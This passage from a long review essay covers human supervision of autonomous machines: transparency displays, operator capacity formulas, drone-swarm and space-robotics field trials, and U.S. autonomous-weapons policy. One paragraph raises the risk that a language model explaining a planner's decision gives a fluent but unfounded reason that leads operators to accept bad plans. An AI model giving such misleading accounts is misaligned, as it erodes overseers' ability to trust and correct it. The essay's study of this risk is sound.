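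The model has no level for the past, although it draws on advice from the engineer John Lee, who wanted operators to see a system's purpose, process and performance, and the history of each. This history helps operators judge forecasts. A crew member who knows that the rover's last ten battery estimates were too optimistic will read "13–22%" differently.

Chen and colleagues expect a transparent display to make people trust an unreliable machine less. The aim is calibrated trust, in which people accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues call accepting wrong advice misuse and rejecting right advice disuse.

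Acceptance alone is a poor measure. Suppose a planner makes 100 recommendations, of which 63 are right, and operators who reject a wrong one always find the right alternative. With one display, operators accept 60 of the right recommendations and 30 of the wrong ones, so they end up with the right plan 67 times. With another, they accept 55 right ones and 10 wrong ones, and end up with the right plan 82 times. The second display is much better, even though operators accept the planner's advice 65 times instead of 90.

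### Tests of the model

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model with a simplified version of IMPACT, the control station for teams of drones. In each of 24 scenarios, software offered two plans and recommended one, which was the better choice 63% of the time. Every participant completed eight scenarios with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, summarize this experiment and several that followed.

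People made better choices as the software displayed more information. Both misuse and disuse fell when it also displayed its reasoning, and trust was higher when it displayed all three levels. Participants took no longer to respond and did not report a higher workload.

Level 3 had combined predictions with uncertainty, so a follow-up separated them. Other experiments used a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad.

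| Experiment | What the display added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drone plans, first | Reasoning, then predictions with uncertainty | Better choices; higher trust with all three levels |
| Drone plans, second | Predictions, then uncertainty | Uncertainty improved choices, mainly by helping people reject wrong advice; no significant rise in trust |
| Squad robot, first | Reasoning, then predictions with uncertainty | Reasoning raised trust; the rest did not raise it further |
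| Squad robot, second | Predictions, then uncertainty | Predictions improved awareness and trust; uncertainty added nothing |

The second drone experiment is encouraging because people made better choices without trusting the software more, which is what calibration requires. The results for displaying uncertainty may be mixed because the tasks differed. Someone choosing between two drone plans can use the fact that one is riskier, whereas the squad robot adapted to events by itself, which may have left people with fewer decisions that uncertainty could affect. Barnes and colleagues call for more research on where displaying uncertainty helps.

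### Whether more information helps

A fairly consistent set of experiments supports transparency. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that performance improved across their studies as machines became more transparent. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) found that greater transparency helped people use an automated aid more accurately and improved their decision times, workload and trust. Feedback meant to help them calibrate their trust made no difference to accuracy.

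Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, because helpful and harmful displays could cancel each other out. Barnes and colleagues describe a simulated convoy in which short written explanations of the software's route suggestions made people less likely to accept bad suggestions, but superfluous information hurt performance.

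The two sides also measure different things. Transparency has its clearest benefits in studies of whether people correctly accept or reject advice. Judging advice is only part of supervising a machine, and better awareness doesn't guarantee a better overall result. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

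The experiments on change tables suggest that the amount of other work matters too. The same table that helped people with one task burdened people with several. Transparency could follow the same pattern, helping an operator who is weighing one recommendation but not an operator who is also flying an aircraft and answering the radio. Researchers could check this by repeating the drone experiment with and without a demanding second task. If the second task eliminates the benefit, designers should hide the reasoning until the operator asks for it or has time to read it.

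Language models can now turn a rover's log into a few clear sentences, which would help a crew member who has just returned. But a language model describing a separate planner's decision may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. A fluent explanation could then make an operator more likely to accept a bad plan.

Earlier research on written explanations doesn't settle this. Barnes and colleagues describe a simulated robot that explained itself in text, and preliminary results suggested that people were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. That robot's explanations came from the same calculations as its decisions, so they reflected its real reasons. A fair test of language models would include many wrong recommendations, each with a confident explanation, and compare them with a plain display of the numbers. IMPACT already has such a display. Operators can't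 see its planning process, but they can compare the plans' fuel use and time to target on a graph. If written explanations led people to accept more right plans and more wrong ones, they would be increasing trust without improving judgment.

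## How many machines one person can supervise

Good displays and control on request both help only if the operator has attention to spare. An operator who is fully occupied when everything is going well can't attend to a machine in trouble. Each extra machine leaves less spare attention, so designers need to know how many one person can supervise.

### Neglect tolerance and interaction time

Neglect tolerance (NT) is how long a machine keeps performing acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to understand its situation, decide what to do and give it a new command. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple robot that travels in one direction until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Its neglect tolerance is shorter among dense rocks and trees than on open ground. Goodrich and colleagues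 compare neglect to a signal delay, because when an operator turns from one robot to another, the first goes without instructions, as if it were far away.

Suppose several identical rovers can each run for 120 seconds before needing 30 seconds of attention. The operator instructs one rover and leaves it. During the next 120 seconds, they can instruct four others for 30 seconds each, then return to the first just as it needs help. The operator can therefore supervise five rovers:

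machines per operator = NT / IT + 1 = 120 / 30 + 1 = 5

The number of machines one person can supervise is usually called fan-out, the term Olsen and Wood use in *Fan-out*. A machine that needs constant steering has a neglect tolerance close to zero, so its fan-out is about 1.

A longer neglect tolerance isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that designers can increase it just by slowing a robot down. If the rovers travel at half speed, they can run for 240 seconds and one person can supervise nine of them, but the nine cover no more ground than the original five. Greater autonomy can also make a robot harder to instruct. If a smarter rover runs for 240 seconds but needs 80 seconds of instruction, the operator can supervise only four.

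### Time lost to waiting

The formula assumes that the operator attends to each machine as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time (WT) that a machine spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another one or because they haven't noticed the problem:

machines per operator = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

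If each rover waits 30 seconds per interaction, the operator can supervise 120 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 3 rovers instead of five.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on missions against air defenses. Three people used each of four versions of a planning display. The simplest version was a table of times, and the most automated one armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Everyone completed an easier session with seven events that required replanning and a harder one with 13.

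Operators' loss of awareness caused 63% of the waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. For example, some people left a drone circling because they had forgotten to fire at its target. Including all the waits reduced the predicted number of drones per operator in the harder session by between 36%, with the most automated display, and 67%, with another display.

The display that did worst in the harder session predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in improving the future schedule that they neglected drones that needed help now. When waiting time was included, the number of drones they were predicted to be able to manage was below the four they already had. Only three people used each display, which is too few to rank the designs reliably. The researchers also inferred lost awareness from inactivity, so they may have misclassified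 some people who were quietly thinking. But the experiment gives a plausible reason why a helpful planning tool can reduce the number of machines a person can manage.

The two kinds of waiting also affect capacity differently. The operator's time is wasted when a drone waits because nobody has noticed it, but when it waits because the operator is helping another drone, the operator's time is productive and the original formula already counts it. The lower figure is therefore a cautious planning limit, and Cummings and Mitchell say their formula doesn't predict an exact number.

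### What the averages leave out

Under the original formula, each rover takes up 20% of the operator's time, so an operator with five rovers is busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Three rovers would keep the operator below that level, but four would exceed it. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggest that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

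Requests don't arrive at convenient intervals either. Wang, Lewis and Scerri (2006), in *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, distinguish average demand on the operator from simultaneous demands, which cause bottlenecks. Suppose the rovers' neglect and interaction times still average 120 and 30 seconds but vary randomly, following an exponential distribution. Standard queuing theory gives these results:

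| Arrangement | Average wait for attention | Time each operator is busy |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, three rovers | 14 seconds | 55% |
| One operator, five rovers | 37 seconds | 80% |
| Two operators sharing ten rovers | 26 seconds | 85% |

With five rovers, the operator is idle a fifth of the time, yet rovers still wait 37 seconds on average because several sometimes stop together. Two operators who share ten rovers can help each other when this happens. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, NASA researchers Saephan and Sadler (2025) apply queuing theory to teams of pilots who share responsibility for a larger number of aircraft. But a pilot on such a team may have to help an aircraft they haven't been following.

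Switching between machines takes time too. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) separates the time an operator spends choosing which robot to help from the time spent helping it. If choosing takes 10 seconds, each interaction with a rover takes 40 seconds instead of 30, and the operator can supervise four rovers instead of five.

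The formula also assumes that the machines are identical and work independently. For a mixed team, designers can instead add up the share of the operator's time each machine needs, which is IT / (IT + NT). A robot arm that needs 60% of the operator's time leaves enough for only two of the rovers, even before allowing for any waiting. If the machines work together, the operator may also have to coordinate them.

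These differences help explain why published limits vary so much. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled from one to 12 aircraft. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) reports limits of 16 missiles in one experiment and 17 aircraft in studies of air traffic control, and notes that people can supervise fewer machines when they have to do more of the work manually. A limit measured in one task is a poor guide to another unless the machines need similar help at similar intervals.

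### Managing robots singly or as a team

An operator can also manage several robots as a group, which changes what counts as one interaction. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) compares these approaches in four experiments with a total of 80 people.

In one experiment, 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. They either steered it or gave it waypoints. Waypoints left more time for arithmetic, but people then took longer to notice when the robot had stopped. An alarm with a flashing icon removed this delay. Simple alerts may therefore recover some of the capacity operators lose through poor awareness, at least when the robot can detect that it is stuck.

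Another experiment tested whether measurements of neglect and interaction could predict how well 23 people would manage three robots. In the most complex maze, people who had to steer at least two of the robots did better than predicted. The researchers had assumed that people would guide each robot to its goal in turn. Instead, these participants spread the robots out in a "zone defense" and ignored any goal that was far from all of them. This coordinated the team without any new automation, so the predicted limit depended partly on how the researchers expected people to work.

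A third experiment gave 11 people a command that moved three robots together. The robots had to tag three opponents, and each tag took at least two robots. A game of Tetris sometimes took all of the operator's attention. Few people used the team command when the robots stopped after each move, but more used it when the robots automatically resumed searching. With the team command and automatic searching, people spent more of their time on plans that would work without them. Compared with individual commands and the same kind of automatic searching, the robots found opponents more often during the Tetris interruptions but less often while the operator was paying attention.

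In the remaining experiment, 30 people planned routes for three robots that had to arrive at set times while avoiding danger. Each person used four interfaces. One let them adjust individual robots' routes on a map, while the other three let them adjust arrival times or the acceptable level of risk, and software planned the routes. The map interface required more work and led to riskier plans, but people responded faster with it when some areas were off-limits.

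Goodrich and colleagues also cite Wang, Lewis and Scerri's search-and-rescue experiment, whose results strongly favored robots that coordinated with each other over manual control. These studies support giving operators commands for the whole team. However, if a team command fails, an operator can attend to three robots individually but not to a hundred.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

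DARPA's OFFSET program tested much larger teams. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied the final field exercise, in November 2021, when small drones and ground robots searched a mock town at Fort Campbell for targets and hazards.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed a three-dimensional model of the town. Most commands described a task, such as surveying a building, and software chose suitable vehicles nearby. The team prepared longer mission plans in advance, and the commander launched them in stages. Vehicles found their own routes, and drones with low batteries could arrange for replacements. Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments, according to Oregon State University.

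The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. They counted a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) reached that level, which amounts to about 31 minutes in 17 hours.

In the measured shifts with a single commander, totals above 100 included simulated vehicles, so these shifts don't establish that one person can run 100 physical robots. On November 16, for example, the commander deployed 74 physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the total reached 103 only after the team added simulated ones. Simulated vehicles were also easier to manage because they couldn't block each other's paths. Rain moved four of the 12 shifts to a hotel conference room, where all the vehicles were simulated. The largest deployment, with 140 physical vehicles in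 the launch area, had two commanders.

The workload estimates are also rough. The researchers could not track the commanders' eyes because of the headset, so they estimated visual workload from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. The noise meter often failed, and stress seems to have raised some scores. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so a newly trained soldier or firefighter might find the same work harder.

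The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for safety problems, ran the software that assigned vehicles, and walked through the launch area to reactivate drones that simulated enemies had disabled. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided its human work into five roles, with separate people planning the mission and operating the swarm. Counting only the person who gives commands greatly overstates the ratio of machines to people.

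During the first 35 minutes on November 16, when the team was trying to keep as many vehicles as possible moving for visitors, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range. Drones and ground robots blocked each other after launch, and the commander stepped in to free them sooner than usual. The longest continuous overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day. The communications network had been failing, and the commander was trying to get commands through to about 30 simulated vehicles, far fewer than the system could handle in good conditions.

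Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles added to their workload. One described feeling "red lined" when the software's automatic choices couldn't be trusted. At one point the software might have launched real drones instead of simulated ones, endangering people nearby, so the commander had to select each simulated drone by hand. The commander also described "flying blind" because position reports sometimes arrived at least half a minute late.

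The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, allowed only one person to direct each team's robots during a run, though others could help prepare them. The robots searched tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves for objects such as backpacks and mannequins representing survivors. Radio contact often failed underground, so the robots had to explore by themselves for long periods. The one-supervisor rule encouraged teams to build robots with a long neglect tolerance. But each team had far fewer robots than OFFSET's swarms, and even a supervisor with attention to spare couldn't help a robot that was out of radio contact.

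### Whether team commands remove the limit

Optimists argue that the limit applies to the number of commands rather than the number of machines. An operator who can supervise five independent rovers might be able to supervise five groups of 20, or 100 machines, with the same workload, as long as each group needs no more attention than a single rover. OFFSET's automatic assignment of vehicles worked much like this when the software and communications were reliable.

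Sceptics reply that machines can still fail individually. If each of the 100 rovers needs 30 seconds of separate attention once an hour, the interruptions take 50 minutes of every hour. If each needs it only once every ten hours, they take an average of five minutes an hour, but if 20 rovers get stuck at the same moment, the last one waits nine and a half minutes for help. Simultaneous requests also caused Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco blackout, even though its agents shared the work.

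The number of failures matters less if one command can fix them all. When strong wind began bringing down one model of OFFSET drone, the commander tried to recall every drone of that type, a sensible response that poor position data made harder to carry out. Twenty rovers stuck in 20 different places, however, may need 20 separate solutions. Team commands therefore raise the limit most when the machines can handle their individual problems and the operator deals only with shared ones.

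A sudden increase in what an operator has to watch may itself cause difficulty. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched short clips of simulated swarms and named the color of a drone that disappeared. Adding two or four drones between clips had little consistent effect on accuracy, but people tended to do worse after an increase of eight or more than when the number stayed the same. The researchers compared averages without reporting significance tests, and software could do this task. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about suddenly giving one operator all of a colleague's machines.

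To settle the dispute, researchers could test how trained operators who hadn't helped build the system manage 10, 50 and 100 physical machines. Each operator would command machines both individually and in teams. After a long uneventful period, one, five or 20 machines would fail without warning. In some trials a single command could fix every failure, and in others each machine would need a different solution. Some trials would also delay the position reports. Researchers would record how long the last machine waited for help, how many machines were lost, whether the rest of the mission continued, and how much work the support staff did.

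If team commands kept recovery times short even when 20 machines needed different solutions, the optimists would be right that the old limit no longer applied. If recovery was fast only for shared problems, designers would have to base the number of machines per person on the most that were likely to need individual help at once. That could be far fewer than the same person can supervise on an ordinary day.

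## Tests in space and field robotics

Much of the evidence so far comes from students and simulators. Space agencies and robotics laboratories have also tested adjustable autonomy on real machines, sometimes with astronauts at the controls and sometimes on Mars. These trials are more realistic but smaller, and each team has measured success differently.

### What the measures miss

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screens and question the operator. For a rover, they might ask how steep the slope is, whether the wheels are slipping, and whether the battery will last until the rover reaches base. They then compare the answers with the simulation's record. This tests memory, so an operator who knows where to find the battery reading but hasn't memorized it gets the question wrong. The technique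 also requires pausing the task, which isn't possible when a real rover is sliding down a hill.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) needs no pause, because operators rate themselves afterward. In its short version, they give scores from 1 to 7 for how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded, and how much attention they could supply:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

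An operator who answers 6, 3 and 5 scores 8. If a harder mission raises only the demand, from 3 to 6, the score falls to 5 even though the operator understands just as much. SART therefore mixes awareness with workload. An operator who never noticed a jammed wheel may also score well, because people can't report a problem they are unaware of.

The usual questionnaire for workload is NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). It has six scales from 0 to 100, for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly the person thinks they performed. The overall score is an average, often with more weight on the scales the person considers most important. Without weights, someone who answers 50 to everything gets the same score as someone who answers 100 on three scales and 0 on the others. A single rating after a long mission can also fail to show that the workload was very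 high for a few minutes.

Other measures record what people do. Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the operator's first action, and takeover quality covers what happens next, such as collisions or wrong commands. A rover driver who studies the images for two minutes before acting may be doing the job properly, so a short time isn't always good. Researchers can measure appropriate reliance on a machine's advice only if they know the right answer and the machine is wrong often enough. Interventions per task are easy to count in the field, but a two-second correction counts the same as a ten-minute rescue, and a low number can mean that nobody was watching.

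Awareness has rarely been measured in operators working from space. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) describes tests in 2013 in which astronauts on the International Space Station operated a robot on Earth. Each astronaut maintained all three levels of awareness more than 67% of the time. That is encouraging, but an astronaut may still have lacked at least one level for up to a third of the time.

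### Four robots in a Swiss quarry

*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which a team of robots practiced prospecting for lunar resources. The trial took place in February 2025 on snow and wet soil in a quarry near Neuheim, Switzerland. One main operator worked at a station with six screens and no direct view of the site, while geologists at a second station examined the data.

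The robots work autonomously where possible and accept control at three levels:

- At the mission level, robots choose from a shared list of objectives, each tied to a place on the map. The operator can add, remove or prioritize objectives.
- At the task level, the operator directs one robot, for example by sending it to a position or telling it to dig a small trench with its leg.
- At the driver level, the operator steers a robot's body or arm, though the software may still keep it from walking into an obstacle.

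To choose an objective, a robot calculates a score that is higher if the robot is good at that kind of work and falls with distance and battery use. It leaves an objective alone if a teammate has a higher score for it. Suppose a ground measurement is worth 10 points and each meter of travel subtracts 0.5. A patch of soil 4 meters away scores 8, but one 30 meters away scores −5, so the robot won't go there.

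Similarly, Husky, the only wheeled robot, favored targets near its current position because the team had seen slippage in the days before the mission and set a high penalty for long drives. The team had shaped its choices in advance, without taking control during the mission.

The main results come from a single 40-minute run:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Robot time without steering or troubleshooting ("autonomy ratio") | 86% |
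| Average time each robot was under manual control | 8.45% |
| Time the operator was busy | 78.2% |
| Scientific measurements completed | 14 of 17 |
| Rocks and soil patches identified | 18 of 32 |

Oberacker and colleagues describe a team of five robots, but only four took part in this run because water had damaged one of the scouts. That scout was the only robot that could detect rocks by itself, so the operator had to mark targets by hand. Even before the loss, the plan was for the operator to guide the exploration by placing objectives on the map. The 86% therefore measures how independently the robots pursued objectives that came largely from people. It also includes time that robots spent choosing their next objective, even if they were standing still.

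Each robot was under manual control for an average of only 8.45% of the time, but one person had to steer all four, which took 31.4% of the operator's time. Troubleshooting took another 19.5% and monitoring 27.3%. The total is above the 70% at which performance fell in several of the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite.

The autonomy ratio does not include monitoring. Each robot seemed to need only 14% of the operator's attention, so the formula for machines per operator would allow about seven robots. But with four robots, the operator was already busy more than three-quarters of the time. Oberacker and colleagues think the workload should be lower on long missions and recommend adding a person just for steering. Their goal of about ten robots with two or three operators would mean three to five robots per person, about the same as in the quarry.

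The trial also illustrated why a robot should accept control at several levels. A software and network fault kept one robot, Spot, from working autonomously during the first part of the mission. The operator steered it as a mobile camera, which helped guide another robot's first measurements, but Spot accounted for more than half of all the steering.

Husky completed six out of seven measurements, but its readings had little scientific value because its X-ray instrument couldn't detect the light elements that dominated the wet soil. The other science robot took good microscope images. A count of completed tasks wouldn't show this difference in usefulness.

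### Astronauts in orbit, robots on the ground

In the Surface Avatar experiments, astronauts on the space station commanded robots in a mock Martian landscape near Munich. DLR, the German Aerospace Center, ran the series with the European Space Agency (ESA) to test whether a person with minimal training could manage a team of different robots. The astronaut could choose direct control, shared control or delegation, according to *Everything Is Awesome If You Are Part of a (Robotic) Team* (Lii, Krueger and colleagues, 2024). An astronaut could also delegate a task to one robot while operating another. The series had four sessions, according to the Space.com article *Who's a good robot dog?*

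| Session | Crew | Robots | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Frank Rubio | A lander, a humanoid and a rover | Return sample tubes; set up a seismometer |
| January 2024 | Marcus Wandt | Added Bert, a small four-legged robot | Handle a part with two robots at once; find and describe targets |
| July 2024 | Tracy Dyson and Jeanette Epps | The humanoid, the rover and Bert | Find, pick up and store loose screws with Bert |
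| July 2025 | Jonny Kim | Added ESA's larger four-legged Spot | Collect samples; explore a cave after a leg failure |

Some tasks with Bert were hard under direct control. Seidel, Schmidt and colleagues report in *Toward Space Exploration on Legs* that Dyson and Epps each had 25 minutes. They took about 10 minutes to find the right place and walk Bert there, then needed the other 15 to pick up a screw with the magnet on Bert's arm. The signal delay was only about 0.8 seconds, but the video had a low frame rate and gave no sense of depth, and the astronauts couldn't feel when the arm touched the ground. One of them sometimes mixed up the joystick directions. Once they had a screw, both pressed a button that made Bert store it automatically.

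Bert's software also helped when an astronaut switched the joystick from controlling the arm to controlling the legs. The robot can't walk stably with its arm extended, so the software centered the arm before letting Bert walk. The astronauts didn't have to remember this step, whereas IHMC's operators at the DARPA trials had to remember a similar one and forgot it.

DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) describes the final session, in which Kim told Spot to find sample containers and bring them to a transfer station. He then had the humanoid carry them to the lander and moved on to other tasks while the robots worked. He used manual control to pick up a container with the rover and to look around the cave.

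The team on Earth had deliberately jammed one of Bert's legs, and Kim had to deal with this before he could explore the cave. He had Bert try different ways of walking and rated each one until it found a gait that worked on three legs. The robot generated the options and Kim judged them, so he was neither steering it nor simply delegating the task. He finished every task, including the optional ones, in two and a half hours.

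An earlier series of tests with the same humanoid supports the claim that such systems take little training to use. *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin* (2019) reports that astronauts successfully commanded the robot in scenarios they hadn't practiced before their flight.

Seidel and colleagues list every task with Bert as a success for all three astronauts, and DLR reports the same for Kim. However, these successes don't show that choosing the level of control helped, because no astronaut repeated the tasks with a fixed level of autonomy. The strongest finding is that the astronauts could switch between steering and delegating over a real space link, and that they used both.

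### Who drives Perseverance

Drivers on Earth could choose how much to specify when they commanded NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars. According to Jetter, Raule and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-initiative Dynamic Autonomy Through Variable Levels of Immersion and Control (MIDA-VIC)*, drivers could command exact wheel rotations, command simple arcs and turns, or give a goal and let the rover find its own path.

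Perseverance, which landed in 2021, mostly finds its own path between waypoints that people set. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the rover used its onboard navigation software, ENav, for about 90% of 32.1 kilometers of driving, and that ENav increased the average daily distance about tenfold. People still choose the destination and usually set the waypoints no more than 100 meters apart.

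Other work depends more on Earth. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) notes that the longest drives without human involvement still cover only hundreds of meters, and that the onboard software cannot handle unusual situations. Engineers on the ground also check the arm's movements for collisions before the rover makes them. PIXL, an X-ray instrument on the arm, is a little more autonomous. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) describes how it analyzes its data on board and adapts its measurements. It can spend longer on a promising spot, but scientists set the rules for what counts as promising.

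For the drives of December 2025, Anthropic's Claude, running on Earth, did part of the ground planners' job. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude then used overhead images to build a route from ten-meter segments, revised its waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

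Before sending the plans, people ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). They also reviewed the route themselves and made small changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the drivers split the route more precisely there. Perseverance covered 210 meters on the first drive and 246 on the second.

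JPL's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" describes the draft better than the final plan. People reviewed the waypoints and could change them, so this part of the drive was at about level 5 on the ten-level scale. The review was useful because the drivers had images that Claude lacked, whereas the Patriot crew in 2003 had little independent information.

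The engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve route-planning time. Two drives are too few to confirm that, and some of the time saved on drafting may go into reviewing. A long run of good routes could also make drivers less watchful and less able to spot a bad one, as Bainbridge described.

### Cost, risk and trust

Missions often use less autonomy than the technology allows. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues wrote in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, after Remote Agent had flown, that mission managers usually considered intelligent control software an unacceptable risk. Remote Agent was meant to control its spacecraft for the whole mission, but NASA limited it to partial control during a two-week period when little was at stake.

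Freed and colleagues suggest that the best source of trust may be a long history of use. Space software has trouble building that history because managers won't fly it until they trust it. Aircraft makers can build it through many test flights with a pilot ready to take over. Ground trials, such as the 73-day life-support test, can provide some of that experience, but they can't reproduce every condition of a space mission.

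In November 2023, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five professionals from five aerospace companies for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. Several thought autonomy would save money in the long term, partly because companies would otherwise have to train staff for interventions that rarely happen. Another was more skeptical, at least about autonomy for a single mission: "you're spending $100 to save a nickel."

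Concern about risk led the interviewees toward both human control and automation. Some planned to fly new robots under close human control, then automate more once they had data from space. But one worried about operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire" and using up all the propellant. Other choices had little to do with performance. One company let people abort an operation in order to build trust, although an abort at the wrong moment could increase the danger. Another gave astronauts unnecessary work so that they would feel involved in the mission. A manual option therefore does not always mean that engineers think a person would do better.

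Rover teams also find it hard to delegate because they often don't know exactly what they want when planning starts. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who had worked on Curiosity, six of them also on Perseverance. Scientists began with rough ideas, which became more precise as they negotiated with engineers over power, time and safety. Designers of autonomous planners often assume that people can state a complete goal at the start. More autonomy would also leave the ground team less certain of the rover's state, so the team would have to think through more possible outcomes in advance.

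Chan and colleagues expect operators to trust a system more if it assesses risks accurately, explains them clearly and takes the wider mission into account. That is a reasonable inference from the interviews, but the researchers didn't test such a system.

For *Soft Skills for Hard Missions* (Chan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), researchers observed Perseverance's ground team for five Martian days and recorded remarks by about 45 people. They classified 585 remarks and actions. About 39% of these helped the team meet its deadlines, for instance by pointing out a constraint or asking whether someone had made a change correctly. Others explained how an instrument or algorithm worked. An AI that drafts routes can take over some of the planning, but the team still has to agree on where to go and why.

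These interviews are more useful for identifying reasons than for estimating how common each one is. Most of the five aerospace professionals were managers or engineers, and nine of the ten rover operators worked at JPL. People who operate robots at other agencies may have different concerns.

### Small crews, analogue sites and rare failures

All three astronauts completed their tasks with Bert, but this is weak evidence of how often others would succeed. If only half of all astronauts could do it, three in a row would still succeed one time in eight. At the quarry, 14 of 17 measurements succeeded, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of 57% to 96% for the success rate. The true uncertainty is larger, because two robots made all the attempts at one site during one mission. Astronauts also train for years, so their results may not apply to a firefighter who uses a robot twice a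 year.

Analogue sites, which stand in for the Moon or Mars, expose problems that a simulation might leave out, such as the water damage that unexpectedly disabled a scout at the quarry. Failures at these sites are much less serious than in space because staff can walk over to a robot that gets stuck. At the quarry, safety staff stood close enough to disturb the robots' map. Signal delays are also short, so Surface Avatar's results apply more directly to a crew orbiting Mars or living at a base there than to controllers on Earth.

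Rare failures are the hardest to study. To be 95% confident that fewer than one takeover in 100 goes wrong, researchers would need about 300 takeovers without a failure. They can collect cases faster by causing failures on purpose, as the DLR team did with Bert's leg. But they have to think of each failure beforehand, and an astronaut in an experiment probably expects something to go wrong.

Perseverance has operated on Mars for years, but without a second rover under closer human control to compare it with. Its record shows that a machine can drive itself for tens of kilometers on another planet if it can stop and wait for help. The record provides no evidence about people taking control within seconds, because the signal delay makes that impossible from Earth.

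## Tests and rules in military use

A fighter in a dogfight or a missile battery under attack can't stop and wait for an answer, as a rover usually can, so its operator may have only seconds to step in. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a revision of a 2012 directive, sets U.S. policy on what that operator must be able to understand and do.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A missile sent against a particular tank formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to find any tank of a certain model is autonomous. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an engagement before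 it does unacceptable damage. These are at about level 6 or 7 on the ten-level scale, depending on whether the operator learns of an engagement before or after it begins.

The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not require a person to approve every target. It permits autonomous weapons, most of them only after a review by senior officials. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the policy a human operator "has always been in the loop," which is a stronger guarantee than the directive contains.

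The directive also contains a rule for transferring control. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must either end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. When jamming cuts the radio link, ending the engagement is the only option left. This resembles a robotaxi pulling over, except that ending the engagement may also be dangerous if the target is an incoming missile.

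### Testing the interface

The directive has three requirements for the interface, and senior officials must verify them before the military fields any weapon that needs their review:

- Trained operators can readily understand it, for instance because it clearly indicates which actions are theirs and which are the system's.
- It gives transparent feedback on the system's status.
- It provides clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

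The directive calls for realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, but it sets no maximum time or error rate for operators, so testers would have to choose those limits themselves. They could then check each requirement with a different kind of trial.

| Requirement | A possible test | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Operators understand the interface | Freeze a simulation without warning and ask who will perform the next action | Operators wait for the system to act while it waits for them |
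| The status feedback is transparent | Disable a sensor, delay the data or change the mode | Operators notice late, or misidentify the fault |
| Operators can activate and deactivate functions | Order a shutdown during a busy period and over a poor radio link | The wrong function stops, or the right one stops too late |

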